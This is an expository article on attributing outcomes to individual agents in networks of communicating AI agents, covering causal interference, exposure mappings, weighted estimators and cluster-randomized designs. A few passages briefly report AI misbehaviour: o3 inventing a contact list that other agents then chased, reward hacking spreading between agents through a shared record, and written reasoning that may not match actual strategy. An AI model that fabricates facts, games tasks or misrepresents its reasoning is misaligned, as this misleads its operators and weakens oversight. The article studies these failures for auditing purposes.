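# Attributing outcomes to individual agents in networks of communicating AI systems

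## What it means to attribute an outcome to one agent among many

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that can affect what the others do. An agent here is an AI model that acts in steps, uses tools such as a code editor or a web browser, and can send or read messages. Attribution means tracing an outcome back to the agents that produced it, and to the people or companies behind those agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, treats attribution for a single agent as a straightforward matter of record-keeping. Attribution is hard with several agents because each one's work becomes part of the next one's input, and a bad result may not come from any single agent.

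### A team of agents and its communication graph

Fortune (2026) reported in January that the software company Cursor had run hundreds of coding agents at once on a single project. Lin describes three kinds of agent in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Planners explored the code and created tasks. Workers each took a task, finished it and added their changes to one shared codebase. A judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. In one test, the agents spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch and wrote over a million lines of code.

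Suppose a smaller team has a planner, two workers called A and B, a reviewer, and a shared record (a folder of code and notes that all four can open). The team's communication graph has an arrow from each agent to every other agent that can read its output. Arrows run from the planner to both workers, who read their tasks, then from the workers to the reviewer, and from the reviewer back to the planner. The graph also needs arrows from A to B and from B to A because, although they never message each other, both write to the shared record and read it.

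Agents can influence one another through a shared record alone. In *Agora* (2026), 13 coding agents worked for nearly 12 days on one research problem without sharing a conversation or a workspace, and coordinated only by reading and publishing contributions to a common record. A shared file can also spread a mistake. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work side by side. In mid-2025, OpenAI's model o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, running Claude Sonnet, went to look for the list and created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed, and four agents searched for four days. The wasted time could be attributed to o3 or to the agent that created the file.

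### Potential outcomes, and how one message upsets them

*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) gives the standard statement of the vocabulary statisticians use for such questions. A *unit* is what a treatment acts on, here one agent or sometimes a whole team. A *treatment* is whatever an experimenter or auditor changes about an agent, such as its model, its instructions, or a message it receives. The *outcome* is what someone measures afterwards, for instance whether a worker's code runs. A *potential outcome* is the outcome a unit would have under a given treatment, whether or not it received that treatment.

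The causal effect of a treatment on a unit u is the difference Y₁(u) − Y₀(u), where Y₁(u) is the outcome with the treatment and Y₀(u) is the outcome without it. Only one of these outcomes ever happens, so nobody can observe the difference directly. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. The usual workaround is to treat some units, leave others untreated, and compare the two groups' average outcomes.

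That comparison assumes that each unit has just two potential outcomes, one per treatment, which means that a unit's outcome depends on its own treatment and not on any other unit's. This no-interference assumption is part of the "stable unit treatment value assumption" (SUTVA), which *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human-AI Systems* (2026) credits to Cox (1958) and Rubin (1980).

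The assumption that one unit's treatment does not affect another's outcome is sometimes reasonable for AI models. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) compared two wordings of a request to a language model across 320 separate calls. No call had any memory of another, so the wording of one was very unlikely to affect the answer to the next. Vaccines are the classic case where the assumption fails, because vaccinating one person changes a neighbour's chance of infection, as *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains.

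As with a vaccine, treating one agent can change the outcome of another agent it messages. Suppose the treatment is an instruction to test code before using it or passing it on. A writes a function and sends it to B in a single message, and B builds a web page on top of it. If A lacks the instruction, the function has a bug, which B catches and repairs only if B has the instruction.

| A has the instruction | B has the instruction | A's function works | B's page works |
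|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no | yes |
| no | no | no | no |

B lacks the instruction in both the second and fourth rows, yet B's page works in one and fails in the other. The instruction therefore has no single effect on B. Giving it to B makes no difference if A has it, but determines whether B's page works if A doesn't. If an experimenter flipped a coin to choose which agent got the instruction, and the coin picked A, both agents would succeed. The experimenter would conclude that the instruction does nothing, even though giving it to both agents rather than neither turns two failures into two successes. If the coin picked B, the same comparison between the agents would show a large effect.

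The number of treatment combinations that an outcome can depend on grows quickly, from four with two agents to more than a million with twenty. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* makes the same point about infants in one household, where a baby's potential outcome has to account for the treatment of every other baby in the home. Statisticians reduce the number of combinations with exposure mappings, which keep only the few features of everyone's treatments that seem to matter for one unit.

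Interference between agents can also be very large. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) found that a model that rarely cheated on a programming task when working alone cheated nearly every time once the shared record contained a teammate's accepted cheat.

### Average effects, particular causes, and responsibility

Suppose the team's software fails in use. We might ask what careless testing by one worker does to teams like this in general, whether A's careless testing broke *this* software, or who should pay. People tend to confuse these questions, and answering one often does little to answer the others.

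Statisticians say the general question is about the "effects of causes" and the particular one is about the "causes of effects". The distinction goes back to John Stuart Mill, who warned in 1843 that it is much easier to learn what a given cause does than to learn what caused a given effect. According to *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013), his warning has been largely ignored.

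In 2014, more than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, use the case to distinguish general from specific causation. The plaintiffs had to prove first that Lipitor can cause diabetes (general causation), then that it had done so in the individual cases (specific causation). The court held that they had not established general causation for the three lower doses and left the question open for the highest. It also found that they could not establish specific causation in the two test cases.

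Specific causation can remain uncertain even when both sides agree that a woman took a drug and fell ill. To determine whether the drug caused her illness, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened if she hadn't taken it.

Even good experimental data may not show whether an agent caused a particular failure. Suppose that in a large randomized trial, 20% of runs (complete executions, from start to outcome) fail with a careful worker and 30% fail with a careless one. On average, carelessness raises the failure rate by ten percentage points. Perhaps 20 in every 100 runs would fail with either worker, and carelessness makes 10 more fail. Then it caused 10 of the careless worker's 30 failures, so the chance that it caused any given one is a third. Or perhaps the careful worker fails on entirely different runs, for example because it runs out of time while testing. Then carelessness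 caused all 30, and the chance is 100%. The trial's results would be the same in both cases. Dawid and Musio express this ambiguity as upper and lower bounds on a "probability of causation". Further facts about the case can bring the bounds closer together, but generally don't make them equal.

Responsibility is different because it depends on what each party was supposed to do. Suppose the planner in the same small team tells A to write a function that dates invoices, but mistakenly specifies the wrong time zone. A follows the specification exactly and has no means of checking it. B uses the function in a billing program. The reviewer is required to run the test suite, which has no test for time zones, before approving anything, but approves without running it. Customers get bills with the wrong date.

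A's work is a *but-for cause* of the wrong bills, an event without which the outcome would not have happened. If A's function had used the right time zone, the dates would have been right. A did nothing wrong, though. The reviewer plainly did, but this made no difference, because even if it had acted correctly, the tests would have passed and the same bills would have gone out. Only the planner is both a cause and at fault. An investigator who looks only for causes will therefore miss the reviewer's fault, while looking only for broken rules might lead to fixing the reviewer, which would not stop the same bills from going out next month.

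Reid and colleagues make a related distinction between causal attribution, which identifies the agent that caused an outcome, and principal attribution, which identifies who authorised that agent to act. Investigators can know which agent caused an outcome but not who authorised that agent, for example when it used a login that several people shared. Reid and colleagues also describe "diffuse causation", where many individually reasonable actions together cause harm and no single step is decisive. They think such harm can be attributed only to the participating agents as a group. Formal scores such as the degree of responsibility and the Shapley value are attempts to go further and divide one outcome into shares.

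### How AI agents differ from human subjects

One of Holland's examples is a child who spends a year on a new arithmetic course and cannot go back and take the old one instead. Another is a light switch, where flicking it and looking seems enough to learn its effect. An AI agent is much closer to the switch, because an experimenter can save its state (the model's weights, its instructions, and everything it has read so far), make copies, and run them under different conditions.

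A group of AI agents, unlike a human team, can be restarted repeatedly from the same point, so *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) could test how a message affects an agent's next action. It froze a group partway through a task and continued from that point in three ways: delivering a teammate's message, hiding it, or replacing it with a neutral one in the same format. Average differences in the next action then reflect the message.

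Holland also cautioned that flicking the switch proves little if the light has been flickering by itself. The same problem arises with language models because they normally choose their words partly at random, so two runs from the same saved state can differ even when nobody has changed anything. An experimenter can repeat the run many times or reduce the randomness. Resetting the outside world is harder, because restoring an agent to its state on Tuesday morning doesn't unsend an email that a customer read that afternoon.

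Logs also help, because a developer can keep a transcript of everything an agent read before making a decision, which nobody has for a human employee. Using these transcripts may still be tedious, since the evidence about one failure is scattered across those of several agents. Reid and colleagues also caution that a model's written reasoning may not match the strategy it acts on.

Attribution is also harder when agents are copies of one model, because copies share the same weights and so tend to make the same mistakes even if they never communicate. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) measured this with the cooperative card game Hanabi. Copies of a model read the opening of a game and inferred which hint convention each player was using. For players who had received a hint, and so had given the model some evidence, GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time and Claude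 Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time. Yet the chance that three copies would all misread the same player fell only from 16% for GPT-5.4-mini to 9% for Opus 5.5. If the copies' errors had been independent, it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%. By the paper's measure, three copies of Opus 5.5 were worth about 1.1 independent observers. Mixing models helped a little, with a joint failure rate of 7.5% for four different Claude models.

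Different models also make some of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this overlap is larger among accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture.

When agents A and B make the same mistake, attribution is difficult because B may have picked it up from A, or both may have been going to make it anyway, and the finished work looks the same in either case. One way to address this is to run the same agents without any contact and see how much of the agreement remains. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) made a similar comparison and found both effects. Agents built on the same model family often succeeded and failed together even when they worked separately, and communication often strengthened this correlation, by an amount that varied considerably across tasks.

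Estimates of how much agents influence each other depend on the choice of control. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, put eight copies of one model through 30 rounds of conversation about a budget, then gave them an unrelated personality questionnaire. Their answers shifted more than those of copies with the same briefing and no conversation, by about 0.92 points summed over five traits in each of two scenarios. When agents instead produced a matching amount of text alone, their answers shifted by about 0.7 points more than the no-conversation group's. Roughly three quarters of the apparent social influence therefore appeared without any interaction, and the remainder was too small to distinguish from chance with so few runs. The study's advice to count eight agents that have been talking to each other as one observation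 still holds, because agents in one run share a history.

### Who needs which answer

Developers usually start from a particular failure and want to know its cause. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent research, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe how an invented fact or a wrong tool call passes through successive rounds until its origin is hidden, and argue that finding the responsible agent and step by hand does not scale. After a repair, developers want to know whether runs now fail less often on average.

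Evaluators, who test a model before release, mostly need averages from the start, because no particular incident has happened yet and they want to know how the model will affect the other agents in a team.

An auditor's job is broader, covering both particular causes and responsibility. One company may supply the model, another host it and a third add the safety filters, and each typically sees and controls only its own part. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that audits should be able to establish where a problem occurred, who or what contributed to it, and who should fix it.

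Insurers need to know average effects to set a premium, but to settle a claim they need to know what caused the particular loss and whether somebody else should bear it. Snape (2026), in *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, reports a warning from the insurance broker Lockton that transactions by autonomous agents could change how insurers assess and price risk.

The Lipitor case suggests that courts may need to decide whether this sort of conduct can cause this sort of harm, whether it did so here, and who is liable. In the United States, the question of who is liable is becoming a matter of dispute. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which sets up conflicts over who pays. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) sees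 essential gaps in liability for what agents do, especially the liability of those who develop the underlying models. A claimant could prove which agent caused a loss and still have no legal claim against the company that built its model.

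## Defining effects when agents influence one another

Workers A and B had only four combinations of treatments between them. For a larger group, number the agents from 1 to n, and let zᵢ equal 1 if agent i gets the treatment and 0 if it doesn't. Agent i's potential outcome is then

Yᵢ(z₁, z₂, …, zₙ)

which lists every agent's treatment because any of them might matter. Under the no-interference assumption everything in the brackets except zᵢ drops out. Without it, agent i has 2ⁿ potential outcomes. For 300 agents that is a number with 91 digits, and a run reveals just one of them. Hu, Li and Wager (2021), in *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects*, point out that researchers could define innumerable effects by choosing which of these outcomes to compare, so "the effect of the treatment" no longer has one obvious meaning.

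Identical runs of a language model can end differently. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate tools and skills for AI agents, therefore compares expected outcomes over many runs. Yᵢ can then stand for the probability that agent i makes an error, given every agent's treatment.

### Exposure mappings

Manski (2013), in *Identification of treatment response with social interactions*, placed assumptions about interference on a scale from no interference to every detail of everybody's treatment mattering. Useful assumptions lie in between, for example that a person responds only to treatments within some reference group, or only to how many others were treated and not to who they were.

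Aronow and Samii (2013) turned this idea into a general method in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*. Their exposure mapping is a function that takes the full list of treatments and facts about unit i, such as who its contacts are, and returns a label called i's exposure. The mapping is correct if any two lists of treatments that give i the same exposure also give it the same outcome. Each unit then has one potential outcome per exposure, and the experimenter can compare exposures much as an ordinary trial compares drug and placebo.

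Suppose 300 agents stand in a ring and each reads the output of its two neighbours. The treatment is a switch to a cheaper model. An agent's chance of error is 0.10, plus 0.20 if it has the cheaper model itself, plus 0.15 for each neighbour that has it:

Yᵢ = 0.10 + 0.20zᵢ + 0.15(zᵢ₋₁ + zᵢ₊₁)

An exposure mapping that records an agent's own treatment and its number of treated neighbours reduces the 2³⁰⁰ possibilities to six.

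| Chance of error | No treated neighbour | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent untreated | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Agent treated | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

Aronow and Samii used a mapping of this sort to study a programme against conflict among American middle-school pupils. Half of 56 schools hosted the programme, and in those schools a random half of an eligible group took part. The mapping recorded whether a pupil's school hosted the programme, whether the pupil took part, and whether any of the pupil's friends did. The outcome was whether pupils reported wearing a wristband that the programme gave out to show public support for norms against conflict. Taking part raised the share who did by about 30 percentage points compared with pupils at schools without the programme. Having a friend who took part, without taking part oneself, raised it by about 15 points, with a 95% interval of roughly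 8 to 23. Comparing participants only with non-participating schoolmates who had a participating friend would have shown about half of the programme's effect.

### Direct, spillover, total and overall effects

In 2008 Hudgens and Halloran defined effects for trials that randomly assign each group a treatment policy, then randomly choose which of its members to treat. Their definitions compare two policies, such as α₁, which gives each agent in the ring the cheaper model with probability 75%, and α₀, which does so with probability 25%. Write ȳ(1, α) for the average outcome of a treated agent when policy α governs the other agents, ȳ(0, α) for that of an untreated agent, and ȳ(α) for the average over all agents. In *Causal Inference and Networks*, Buchanan writes the effects as differences between these averages.

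| Effect | Definition | In the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | ȳ(1, α) − ȳ(0, α) | 0.20 under either policy |
| Indirect, or spillover | ȳ(0, α₁) − ȳ(0, α₀) | 0.325 − 0.175 = 0.15 |
| Total | ȳ(1, α₁) − ȳ(0, α₀) | 0.525 − 0.175 = 0.35 |
| Overall | ȳ(α₁) − ȳ(α₀) | 0.475 − 0.225 = 0.25 |

The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. The overall effect is smaller because it averages over all agents, including the quarter that don't get the cheaper model under α₁ and the quarter that do under α₀.

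"Total effect" also has a more common meaning, the average outcome if every agent had the treatment minus the average if none had. Shirani and Bayati (2025) use it this way in *On Evolution-Based Models for Experimentation Under Interference*. Hudgens and Halloran's total and overall effects both equal this quantity when α₁ treats every agent and α₀ treats none. In the ring, the chance of error is 0.60 if all 300 agents have the cheaper model and 0.10 if none does, so the total effect in this sense is 0.50.

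### Why an ordinary experiment finds 0.20

Suppose an experimenter flips a coin for each agent to decide which model it gets, then subtracts the untreated agents' error rate from the treated agents'. The coin flips are independent, so treated and untreated agents both have one treated neighbour on average. The treated agents' error rate is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.45, and the untreated agents' is 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25. The difference is 0.20, which is less than half of the total effect because the neighbours' influence adds 0.15 to both rates and the subtraction removes it.

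A larger experiment would make the estimate of 0.20 more precise. According to *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* (2017), the usual comparison estimates the expected effect of changing a single unit's treatment while the rest of the experiment stays as it is. That estimate is useful for a decision about one agent but wrong for a decision about all 300.

Hu and colleagues define the average indirect effect to measure what the direct effect leaves out. It is the sum of the changes in every *other* unit's outcome when one unit's treatment changes, averaged over all the units whose treatment could be changed. In the ring, switching one agent to the cheaper model raises the chance of error by 0.15 for each of its two neighbours, so the average indirect effect is 0.30. Adding the direct effect of 0.20 gives 0.50.

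The direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect. Hu and colleagues prove that when independent coin flips decide the treatments, their sum is the effect of raising everyone's treatment probability by a tiny amount. In the ring, each extra treated agent does the same damage however many are already treated, so this sum equals the total effect. Suppose instead that an agent's neighbours raise its error rate only when both have the cheaper model, and then by 0.30. Treating everybody rather than nobody still raises the error rate by 0.50. But in a trial that treats one agent in ten, a treated agent's neighbours seldom have a second treated neighbour, so the indirect effect is only 0.06 and the sum is 0.26. A small pilot can therefore make a new model look much safer than it would be in a full rollout.

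### Weighting agents by their exposure

The coin-flip experiment does contain the information needed to estimate the total effect. By chance, some agents and both their neighbours have the cheaper model, which gives those agents the same exposure they would have if every agent had it. Other agents are untreated and have two untreated neighbours. Each of these exposures requires three specific coin-flip results, so each has probability ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8, and about 37 of the 300 agents are in each group.

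Aronow and Samii estimate the average outcome under an exposure d with a formula that Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952 for survey samples:

μ̂(d) = (1/n) × the sum of Yᵢ/πᵢ(d) over the agents whose exposure was d

Here Yᵢ is the observed outcome, and πᵢ(d) is the probability that agent i would get exposure d. The experimenter can calculate this probability from the coin flips and the communication graph, or approximate it by simulating the coin flips many times. Dividing by 1/8 multiplies each outcome by 8, so each agent in a group represents eight. Suppose 24 of the 40 agents in the fully treated group err, as do 4 of the 35 in the fully untreated group. The two estimates are 8 × 24/300 = 0.64 and 8 × 4/300 ≈ 0.11, and their difference is 0.53. The estimate averages exactly 0.50 over all possible coin flips.

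In the ring, every agent has the same weight. In real networks, some agents have many more contacts than others, so the weights are essential. Aronow and Samii simulated a treatment spreading through friendships in American schools, with the number of after-school activities as the outcome. The true effect of having a treated friend was about half an activity. A plain comparison between exposed and unexposed pupils overstated this by 0.42 activities, because pupils with many friends were more likely to have a treated one and already did more activities. The weighted estimates showed no noticeable bias.

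The weighted estimate of 0.50 is much noisier than the treated-minus-untreated difference. If the agents in the ring err independently once their exposures are settled, its standard error is about 0.17, compared with about 0.055 for the difference. Estimating the total effect as precisely as the direct effect would require nearly ten times as many agents in the ring. This is partly because three quarters of the agents belong to neither group and contribute nothing, and partly because the size of each group varies. If 50 agents happen to land in the fully treated group and 30 of them err, their error rate is an ordinary 60%, but the formula gives 8 × 30/300 = 0.80.

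Aronow and Samii recommend Hájek's refinement, which divides by the sum of the weights actually drawn instead of by n. In this example the formula would then give 0.60. The refinement adds a slight bias but cuts the standard error of the total effect in the ring to about 0.09.

Estimates quickly become less precise as agents gain connections. *Limitations of design-based causal inference and A/B testing* (Basse and Airoldi, 2017) shows that the leading term in the variance grows with 2ᵐ − 1, where m is the number of units in a neighbourhood, counting the unit itself. In the ring, m is 3 and the factor is 7. If each agent read ten others, the factor would be 2,047 and the weight 2,048, and a network of 300 would usually contain no fully treated agent. Basse and Airoldi also considered networks in which any two of N units are connected with the same probability p. The variance shrinks as the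 network grows if p is below 1/N, but not if p is at least 1/√N. With 10,000 agents, the second threshold is about 100 contacts each, far fewer than AI agents have when they all read one shared record.

One response is to count agents as exposed when most, rather than all, of their neighbours are treated. *Data-adaptive exposure thresholds for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator of the Average Treatment Effect* (2024) derives how bias and variance change with the required share of treated neighbours and chooses the threshold that minimizes expected squared error. Another response is cluster randomization, which gives connected agents the same treatment and so makes full exposure common.

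### When the mapping is wrong

The weighted estimate is only as good as the mapping behind it, and a larger experiment does not remove the need to choose one. Basse and Airoldi prove that, without any restriction on who affects whom, an experiment that always treats some agents but not all has no unbiased estimator of the total effect. Independent coin flips could treat all 300 agents, but the standard unbiased estimator then returns zero unless all 300 coins agree. Allowing some bias does not solve the problem. When agents' errors are scored 0 or 1, for any estimator and any number of agents, some set of potential outcomes makes the estimator's average squared error at least 1/8, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.35.

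Errors might surge only once every agent has switched to the cheaper model. A run with half the agents switched cannot rule this out without an assumption about how the two situations are related.

A developer who can restart a whole network of AI agents can partly avoid this problem by running the network once with every agent treated and again with none treated. This becomes expensive with hundreds of agents and is hardly possible when the agents belong to different companies.

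Most experimenters therefore have to use a mapping that they know to be incomplete. Sävje (2021), in *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings*, observes that researchers usually use a mapping both to define the effect of interest and to assume that nothing else affects the outcome. The definition doesn't require the assumption. A vaccine researcher can define an effect on people whose housemates are vaccinated without believing that infection never passes between households. Sävje therefore uses the mapping only to define the effect. The outcome under an exposure becomes an average over all the assignments that would produce that exposure, and the difference between two such averages is the *expected exposure effect*.

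Suppose that agents two places away in the ring each add 0.05 to the chance of error when treated, for example because neighbours quote them. The total effect is now 0.60. An experimenter who still compares "self and both neighbours treated" with "none of the three treated" will get 0.50 on average, because in both groups an average of one of the two more distant agents is treated. This is the effect of treating an agent and its immediate neighbours while, on average, half of the other agents are treated, and it understates the effect of treating the whole ring.

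Sävje proves that such an effect can be estimated precisely even if the mapping leaves out a lot, provided the omissions affect different units in largely unrelated ways. This condition holds in the ring, because two agents share a distant influence only if they are close together. It would fail if a single planner wrote the instructions for all 300 agents and a bad plan made every agent twice as sensitive to its neighbours' mistakes. The run contains only one planner, which either has the cheaper model or doesn't, so adding more agents provides no information about the other case. Experimenters generally can't use the data to test whether the condition holds.

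An effect can be well defined and precisely estimated and still mislead. In *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects Using Exposure Contrasts*, Leung (2026) gives an example in which adding a second treated neighbour never lowers anyone's outcome, yet the comparison between units with two treated neighbours and units with one is negative. The units are in identical groups of four. In each group, only unit 1's outcome ever changes, and when unit 1 is treated, its outcome depends on which of its neighbours are treated.

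| Treated neighbours of unit 1 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 and 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 |

Treating a second neighbour always raises unit 1's outcome, whichever neighbour was treated first. But suppose the experimenter randomly assigns each group to have either units 1, 2 and 3 treated or units 1 and 4 treated. Unit 1's outcome is then 1.5 with two treated neighbours and 2 with one. If the outcome is a number of errors, a second treated neighbour always harms unit 1, but here it appears to help because the comparison replaces the influential neighbour 4 with the weaker pair 2 and 3.

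The reversal occurs only when the mapping ignores something important (here, *which* neighbour is treated) and the treatments are correlated. Both conditions could easily hold in teams of AI agents. A reviewer's output may matter far more than a worker's, and a company that changes models one supplier at a time will change certain agents together. Leung shows that if the experimenter flips a separate coin for each unit, comparisons based on the number of treated neighbours are averages of one-way changes, so they cannot have the wrong sign when those changes all have the same sign. In the four-unit example, separate coin flips make the comparison positive.

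Leung presents this as a correction to Sävje, whose discussion implied that the expected exposure effect is causal whenever the treatment is randomized. Both results hold, but Leung's matters more to an auditor, who presumably wants to know the effect of one more bad neighbour. Independent coin flips protect the sign of the answer but make full exposure rare, which causes the noise in the ring. Leung also finds conditions under which comparing clusters with different shares of treated units is safe, so experimenters who randomize clusters may be able to keep this protection.

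### When outputs spread

In the ring so far, an agent responds to its neighbours' *treatments*. Real agents can't see those. They read messages and files, so a neighbour's cheaper model affects them only through what it writes. A neighbour that errs for some other reason does the same harm.

When one unit's outcome affects another's, economists call it interference through outcomes. Menzel (2025), in *Fixed-Population Causal Inference for Models of Equilibrium*, explains why this undermines exposure mappings. Even if each unit responds only to its immediate neighbours, those neighbours' outcomes depend on their own neighbours, so distant treatments also affect the unit. A researcher who knows exactly which outputs an agent reads still doesn't know the exposure mapping, because the influence passes through the outcomes its neighbours would have had under other treatments.

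The difference shows if we change the ring so that an agent's chance of error is 0.10, plus 0.20 if it has the cheaper model, plus 0.30 times each neighbour's chance of error. The chances settle at 0.75 if every agent has the cheaper model and at 0.25 if none does. The total effect is again 0.50, but it now builds up over rounds of reading and rewriting. Switching a single agent to the cheaper model raises the chances of error as follows.

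| Round | The agent itself | Each agent one step away | Two steps | Three steps | Sum over the ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.060 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.236 | 0.060 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.236 | 0.076 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.44 |
| Settled | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.028 | 0.009 | 0.50 |

The agent's influence spreads one step further each round, and by the third round some of its errors come back to it through its neighbours. The definition of the effect should therefore include the number of rounds. The measured effect is 0.32 if the test stops after two rounds and up to 0.50 if the agents continue.

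The mapping that worked before is now incomplete. Comparing agents whose own treatment and both neighbours' treatments are "on" with agents for whom all three are "off" gives 0.42 once the ring has settled. Extending the mapping to two steps raises this to 0.47, but five coins must now agree and the weight rises from 8 to 32. The remaining error is tolerable here only because the influence falls by two thirds with every step. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) describes earlier work by Leung on mappings limited to a fixed number of steps. That work gives conditions under which the weighted estimate converges to a well-defined effect, mainly that influence decays quickly with distance.

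Influence between agents doesn't always decay. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) report that agents that could see how often others had recommended a song produced extreme and unpredictable collective choices. Menzel notes that when outcomes feed back on one another, the same treatments may be compatible with more than one stable result, so an effect also depends on which result the group settles into.

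Menzel's remedy is to define the direct effect more narrowly, as the average change from switching one unit's treatment at a time while all others keep the treatments they had in the experiment. An experimenter can estimate this effect without a correct mapping, using the same kind of weights as before, but it applies only to the mix of treatments that occurred. For example, a direct effect estimated in a network where half the agents ran the cheaper model may not hold in one where nearly all do.

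Shirani and Bayati track how the whole distribution of outcomes changes from one round to the next as random treatments reach different parts of the network, then use that pattern to project what would happen if everybody or nobody were treated. This doesn't require knowing who influences whom. They illustrate it with seven people, some of whom hear about the benefits of exercise and pass the news on. If person 1 and person 2 are friends, the friendship affects how much person 2 exercises over the following days, even if nobody recorded it. The method fails if outcomes have a strong trend of their own, or if the treatment changes the channels of influence. The second problem is a concern with AI agents, because an agent given a new model may well write to different agents or write to them more often.

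### From estimands to audit questions

Each of these quantities answers a question that somebody responsible for a network of agents might ask. The values are for the original ring.

| Audit question | Estimand | Value |
|---|---|---|
| If we replace this one agent, how much worse does its own work get? | Direct effect | 0.20 |
| What does replacing this one agent do to the others? | Average indirect effect, summed over the others | 0.30 |
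| What happens to agents we leave alone if the share we replace rises from 25% to 75%? | Hudgens and Halloran's indirect effect | 0.15 |
| What does that same rise do to the network's error rate? | Overall effect | 0.25 |
| What if we replace every agent instead of none? | Total effect | 0.50 |

An auditor who asks only the first question will clear a model that does more damage to its neighbours than to its own work.

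"Replace" also needs a definition. Zhang separates whether to switch a component on from whether to replace component B with component A, and the same distinction applies to agents. Removing a reviewer, giving it a different model and handing its job to a person are separate treatments, each with its own effect. If a new reviewer improves the team's work but uses twice the computation, the comparison measures the combined effect of the new reviewer and the extra computation. It doesn't show whether the old reviewer would have done as well with the same resources.

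The second question in the table is about one agent, while the estimand is an average over all agents. In the ring this makes no difference, because every agent has the same position. Suppose instead that 299 workers read one planner's output, no agent reads the workers' output, and a planner with the cheaper model adds 0.15 to each worker's chance of error. Switching the planner to the cheaper model causes about 45 extra errors among the other agents, and switching a worker causes none. The average indirect effect is about 0.15, which matches neither the planner's effect nor a worker's. A single run cannot measure the planner's effect, because the planner uses only one model per run. The auditor has to run the network repeatedly, choosing the planner's model at random each time, and compare the workers' errors under the two models.

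## Randomized designs for networks of agents

If an experimenter flips a separate coin to assign a model to each agent on the ring, the result is either a precise estimate of the wrong quantity (0.20, when the total effect is 0.50) or a noisy estimate of the total effect. Both problems arise because most agents have at least one neighbour with a different model. Flipping one coin per group of neighbours helps because agents in the same group always get the same model.

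### Graph cluster randomization

Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2013), in *Graph Cluster Randomization*, developed this idea for companies that test new features on social networks. The experimenter first defines full exposure, for example as an agent and all its neighbours having the cheaper model, or the agent and at least three quarters of its neighbours having it. They then divide the communication graph into clusters and flip one coin per cluster to decide which model all its members get. If full exposure requires all the neighbours, an agent's chance of it now depends on how many clusters the agent and its neighbours belong to. With fair coins, the chance is 1/2 for one cluster and 1/4 for two. The Horvitz–Thompson weights are the inverses of these chances, as before.

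Suppose each cluster in the ring is three consecutive agents. The middle agent has both neighbours in its own cluster, so its weight is 2. The outer two each have one neighbour in another cluster, so their weights are 4. When each agent had its own coin flip, every agent's weight was 8.

Ugander and colleagues calculated the variance of the weighted estimate for a ring in which all fully treated agents have the same outcome and all fully untreated agents have an outcome of zero. Up to a common factor, the variance is 7.5 when each agent is assigned by a separate coin flip and c/2 + 2 + 4/c when clusters of c agents are assigned together. It is lowest, at 4.8, with clusters of three, and rises to 7.4 with clusters of ten. Larger clusters allow smaller weights, but they also cause whole blocks of agents to enter or leave the estimate together.

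Clusters are harder to choose in a less regular graph. Ugander and colleagues pick an agent, mark every agent within two steps of it, then pick another from those still unmarked, until none is left. Each agent then joins the cluster of the nearest picked agent. Their proof requires that, beyond the first step, going one step further out never multiplies the number of agents reached by more than some constant κ. An agent and its neighbours then belong to at most κ³ clusters, however many neighbours there are. The variance grows only in proportion to the number of neighbours, whereas it grows exponentially when each agent is randomized independently.

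### How large to make the clusters

In *Design and analysis of experiments in networks*, Eckles, Karrer and Ugander (2014) study experiments that keep the clusters but drop the weights, subtracting the untreated agents' average outcome from the treated agents'. They prove that when influences are additive, as in the ring, this difference includes all the influence within clusters and none of the influence between them.

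For a cluster of m consecutive agents in the ring, the calculation is short. Each agent has two neighbours, so the cluster receives 2m influences, each worth 0.15 if the neighbour is treated. Two of these come from outside, one at each end. The outside neighbours have their own coins, so on average treated and untreated clusters receive the same influence from them, and the subtraction removes it. The other 2m − 2 influences remain:

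difference = 0.20 + 0.15 × (2m − 2)/m = 0.50 − 0.30/m

The average estimate is 0.20 for m = 1, 0.40 for m = 3 and 0.47 for m = 10. But the number of independently assigned units is 300/m, so clusters of ten leave only 30.

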